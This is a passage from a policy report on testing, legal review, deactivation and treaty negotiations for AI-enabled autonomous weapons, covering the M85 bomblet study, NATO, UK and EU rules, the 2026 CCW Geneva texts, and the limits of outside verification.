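Israel fired shells carrying M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. Colin King, a former British army bomb disposal officer, and the Norwegian researchers Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern compared the number of unexploded bomblets at places the shells had hit with the number the shells had carried. Their study, *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), put the failure rate of the self-destructing version at about 10%, or roughly five duds per shell. Test firings before the war had produced rates of around 1% or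 2%.

The field figure is less precise than a laboratory result. Clearance teams go where people have reported duds, so they may miss the shells that worked perfectly, which would make the estimate too high. They may also miss duds buried in soft soil, which would make it too low. Some of the gap between the field and advertised rates could also come from definitions, since not every dud is hazardous. But even if the true rate of hazardous duds was only 5%, it would still be more than 80 times the advertised rate.

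Test ranges tend to have hard, level ground, while the bomblets in Lebanon fell on slopes, trees and soft earth. The self-destruct fuse, meant as a backup, also seems to have shared a weakness with the main fuse. It starts only when the bomblet arms itself in the air, so a fault in arming can disable both.

### What carries over to AI

Automatic expiry works as well for a drone as for a mine, because a timer needs neither a radio link nor an operator. The mines protocol shows that a treaty can set a numerical standard for a safety feature, and the M85 shows that someone has to check whether the weapon meets that standard where armies use it.

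However, an expiry time doesn't help a weapon choose the right target. A mine that reliably destroys itself on day 30 can kill a farmer on day two, and a drone with a 40-minute timer can attack an ambulance after 20 minutes. These treaties mostly limit the danger a weapon leaves behind, whereas most of the harm from a faulty image model would happen during the mission.

A failure rate also means something different for software. If 10% of a large batch of fuses are faulty, roughly 10% will fail in most attacks. But an image model's error rate can jump in every drone at once when the enemy finds an effective decoy. A percentage limit like the one in the mines protocol would suit a drone's timer or abort circuit, but not its choice of targets.

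### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, comes closest to an international duty to examine AI-capable weapons before use. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

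Article 36 doesn't specify a procedure, require any particular test or oblige a state to publish the result. In practice, lawyers examine how an army expects to use the weapon. They need test evidence for this, because a munition that can't distinguish ambulances from tanks might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful in a town.

The duty to review applies to a "new" weapon, so it is unclear when a weapon that changes needs another review. If engineers retrain the munition's model every week, reviewing each version would mean 52 reviews a year. If lawyers reviewed only the first version, their conclusions would be about a model that the army no longer uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in a 2006 guide that states also review modified weapons, but no treaty defines how large a modification has to be. It would be sensible to start a new review when an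 update changes which targets the weapon attacks or how often it attacks protected vehicles, and to let engineers run ordinary retests after smaller updates. A weapon that learns during a mission is even harder to review, because it can change between reviews without anyone deciding to change it.

It is also unclear how much of a network lawyers should review. One sensor may detect a vehicle, another may confirm it, software elsewhere may select it as a target and a drone may attack it, and each role can pass to a different machine in the next attack. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) considers whether the definition that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026 would make such sensors and software part of the weapon, and so arguably subject to review. A wide reading could extend review to nearly every computer at a headquarters, while a narrow one would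 leave out the targeting software, where the mistake may start.

### Allied policies and the EU's exclusion

Several governments have adopted policies more detailed than Article 36, although none is a treaty. The table compares the *Political Declaration* with the principles NATO adopted in 2021 and those Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2022.

| Policy | Testing over the life cycle | Traceability | Deactivation |
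|---|---|---|---|
| *Political Declaration* | Testing within defined uses, plus checks that systems which keep learning stay safe | A state's own defence staff can audit methods, data and documents | An example of an appropriate safeguard |
| NATO | Testing within defined uses, including through NATO or national certification | Review of methods and sources, with validation by NATO or its members | Systems must allow steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" |
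| Britain | Regular review, especially when systems learn or move to new contexts | Design must help the relevant people understand the system and its outputs | No separate duty, but "clearly defined means" of human control |

NATO's principles are close to the American ones, which is unsurprising because many members' forces have to operate together. They also give the alliance a role in checking, whereas the *Declaration* leaves audits to each state. Steene and Jenks quote NATO's principle on bias, which explicitly mentions data sets, while the *Declaration*'s does not. This would matter in the ambulance case if the training images contained hardly any ambulances.

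Britain's wording is the most useful when an army moves an unmodified drone from the desert to a city, because the British principle refers directly to new contexts. The American directive's rule on new senior reviews may not cover that move. The British principle's weakness is that it does not specifically require a way to stop the system. A more detailed British directive, *JSP 936* (2024), sets out how the ministry's staff should apply the principles and makes senior officers in the ministry's main organisations responsible for doing so.

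The European Union's AI Act is binding but excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as loitering munitions. It requires high-risk civilian systems, including some used in factories and hospitals, to have automatic logs and a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. If a company sells the same image model to an army and a civilian police force, the exclusion doesn't cover the police version.

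### The Geneva text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 the member states asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without a human operator stepping in. The word "capable" makes this broader than the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on how the military intends to use it. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair recorded that neither the system's design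 purpose nor its main function matters. A munition that can choose its own targets would therefore probably count even if the army had switched that function off, at least if someone could easily switch it back on.

The group's chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attack's planners have themselves identified, as in the Pentagon's directive, and not a general class such as tanks. This understanding is on record but is not part of the definition, so a government could later dispute it.

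The most detailed proposals on testing and stopping come from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025. The September report replaced that draft after many changes, so the table shows what negotiators were considering, not necessarily what they adopted.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | should |
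| Limits | Restrictions on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | should |
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | should |
| Testing | Trials that include realistic simulations of operations | should |
| Legal review | Reviews of new weapons and of later changes with a significant effect on targeting | should |
| Incidents | Internal investigation and reporting of possible violations of the law of war | must |

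The draft's clause on stopping uses terms from the mines protocol but is less strict. The protocol requires two mechanisms for scattered anti-personnel mines and sets maximum failure rates. The draft says "and/or", so one mechanism would be enough, and it sets no maximum failure rate. A munition that searches for two hours, can't be recalled and then destroys itself could comply, even if it attacked an ambulance in the first ten minutes. A stricter clause would require both an abort control and an automatic expiry, except for weapons whose flight is too short for anyone to intervene.

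The draft's clause on modifications is better than the one in the Pentagon's directive, which lists changes to "algorithms", a term that may or may not include retraining. The draft instead refers to a modification's effect on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, so it would cover a retrained model that starts attacking ambulances. The draft is weak on traceability because it requires states to investigate possible violations but not to keep the sensor images, model versions and operator commands that an investigator would need.

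Some of the later changes are public. In a session on 3 September, which an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records, the chair explained the latest revision:

- The chair removed a paragraph against making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and the chair worried that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.
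- "Material" replaced words such as "substantially", which the chair considered unhelpfully ambiguous. The House of Representatives' defence bill uses "material" too, but neither text explains how large a material change is.
- States would have to make sure that people can understand a weapon's use and effects. They would no longer have to make sure that people do understand them.

An army could comply with the last change by writing a good manual, even if no operator read it. The December wording would have given outsiders a reason to ask about training and drills. Armenia also wanted the text to cover transfers of autonomous weapons to other countries. Without such a clause, an exporter would have no specific duty to tell the buyer about the limits of its tests.

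The adopted elements don't create new law. Turkey, which exports armed drones, stated for the record that it reads even the word "must" as referring only to obligations a state already has. It also rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had asked the group in its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), to make the life-cycle measures, including testing, legal requirements.

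The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that all 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states supported using the group's elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 in a joint statement a year earlier.

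### The decision of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had two proposed timetables when the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

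The states instead agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The talks could therefore produce a protocol with detailed duties to test and deactivate weapons, a voluntary code with the same wording, or nothing.

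Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the mandate narrowed on the final night. At about 2:00 the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold supports a treaty and considers the outcome a failure. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni confirmed that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate". Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows with restrictions.

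These accounts agree on the facts and differ mainly in what they compare the result with. The result is clearly weaker than most members wanted, but a little stronger than another round of open-ended discussion, because the group now has a deadline and has to produce a text.

The United States favoured voluntary norms and opposed a commitment to binding rules. This fits its approach since the *Political Declaration*, which has much of the same content but is not legally binding. Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should decide how people control them. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate also said that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Israel also opposed binding rules.

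**China** has been less explicit. At the same meeting it welcomed the report and supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that everyone could accept. In earlier papers China described a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all of the listed features to be unacceptable, a ban would cover very little, since adding an off switch would be enough to escape it, though the ban would at least make the off switch a condition of legality.

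**Most states seek a treaty.** Reuters counted around 100 in favour of binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported or were open to them. Many want what Switzerland called a "two-tier approach", which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Austria argues that separate national policies would lead to conflicting interpretations of the law, and that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

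The consensus rule gives every member a veto, so a single determined opponent matters more than a large majority. If each of 128 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28% (0.99^128). This calculation is a simplification, because states don't decide independently and diplomats can trade concessions.

Supporters could therefore negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after the CCW failed to ban them. They would probably get stronger rules sooner, and the rules might put some pressure on countries outside the treaty. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those conventions and would probably stay out of this one too. A weak protocol that all three accepted could cover more of the world's autonomous weapons than a strict treaty without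 them. That is a good reason to use the two years in Geneva, but not to wait indefinitely if Russia still rejects the word "negotiate" in 2028.

### What outsiders could verify

Even a binding treaty might do little if nobody could tell whether states were complying. The *Declaration* only commits governments to release "appropriate information" about how they implement it. Under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles. Most duties concerning AI are harder to check, partly because a software update can change a system after it has been inspected.

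| Duty | What an outsider could check | Could a software change undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead disables itself through a mechanical timer or a dying battery | Take apart and test a random sample | No, if software doesn't control the mechanism |
| The weapon has a short range | Measure the battery or fuel tank | No, not beyond the physical limit |
| An operator can abort an attack | Watch a demonstration | Yes |
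| The weapon breaks off when it loses its link | Jam a sample during a trial | Yes |
| The weapon attacks only approved types of target | Show a sample various vehicles | Yes |
| Engineers retest the weapon after changes | Read the reports, if the state shares them | Yes, the next version may be untested |
| The weapon records its attacks | Examine the logs, if the state shares them | Yes, for later missions |

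Inspectors could watch 300 drones break off their attacks under jamming, and a week later the army could install software that makes them continue. The drones would look the same, and an outside observer who sees one hit a tank can't easily tell whether a person approved the target. The army may intend to comply when it signs the treaty, then change the setting during a war because its drones keep turning back.

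Digital fingerprints could help a little. A state could deposit a hash of each approved model with a neutral organisation, without revealing the model. After a disputed strike, the state would show investigators the model, and they could confirm that nobody had altered it since the deposit. But this wouldn't prove that the drone had carried that model. A chip in the drone could sign a record of the software it was running, but the investigators would then have to trust a chip that the accused state controlled. Turkey's objection to sharing source code and training data suggests that some governments would resist even this limited inspection.

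Outsiders can learn more when a failure leaves physical evidence. The M85 investigators could estimate a failure rate without Israel's cooperation because the duds were on the ground in Lebanon. A munition that attacks an ambulance usually destroys itself, and investigators can't tell from the crater whether the cause was a faulty model, a mistaken officer or a deliberate attack. A drone that crashes without exploding is more informative because engineers might recover its software and find out whether it carried out abort commands, although a single drone would reveal little about the rest of the fleet.

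Some duties need more checking than others. An army wants weapons that hit the right targets and don't attack its own troops, so it will do some testing without an inspector. It has a much stronger motive to ignore a rule that makes its drones turn back under jamming or limits how long they can search, and a software change can remove either restriction within minutes.

Negotiators could therefore put the most important limits into hardware. For example, they could require every munition that operators can't recall to contain a mechanical timer that permanently disables its warhead within a time limit set by the treaty. If inspectors tested 299 randomly chosen timers and all of them worked, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that batch were faulty. A government could still replace the timers in secret, but it would have to open every munition. The timer also wouldn't stop a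 munition from attacking an ambulance before the time ran out, so the treaty would still need rules on testing and targets, which outsiders could only partly verify.
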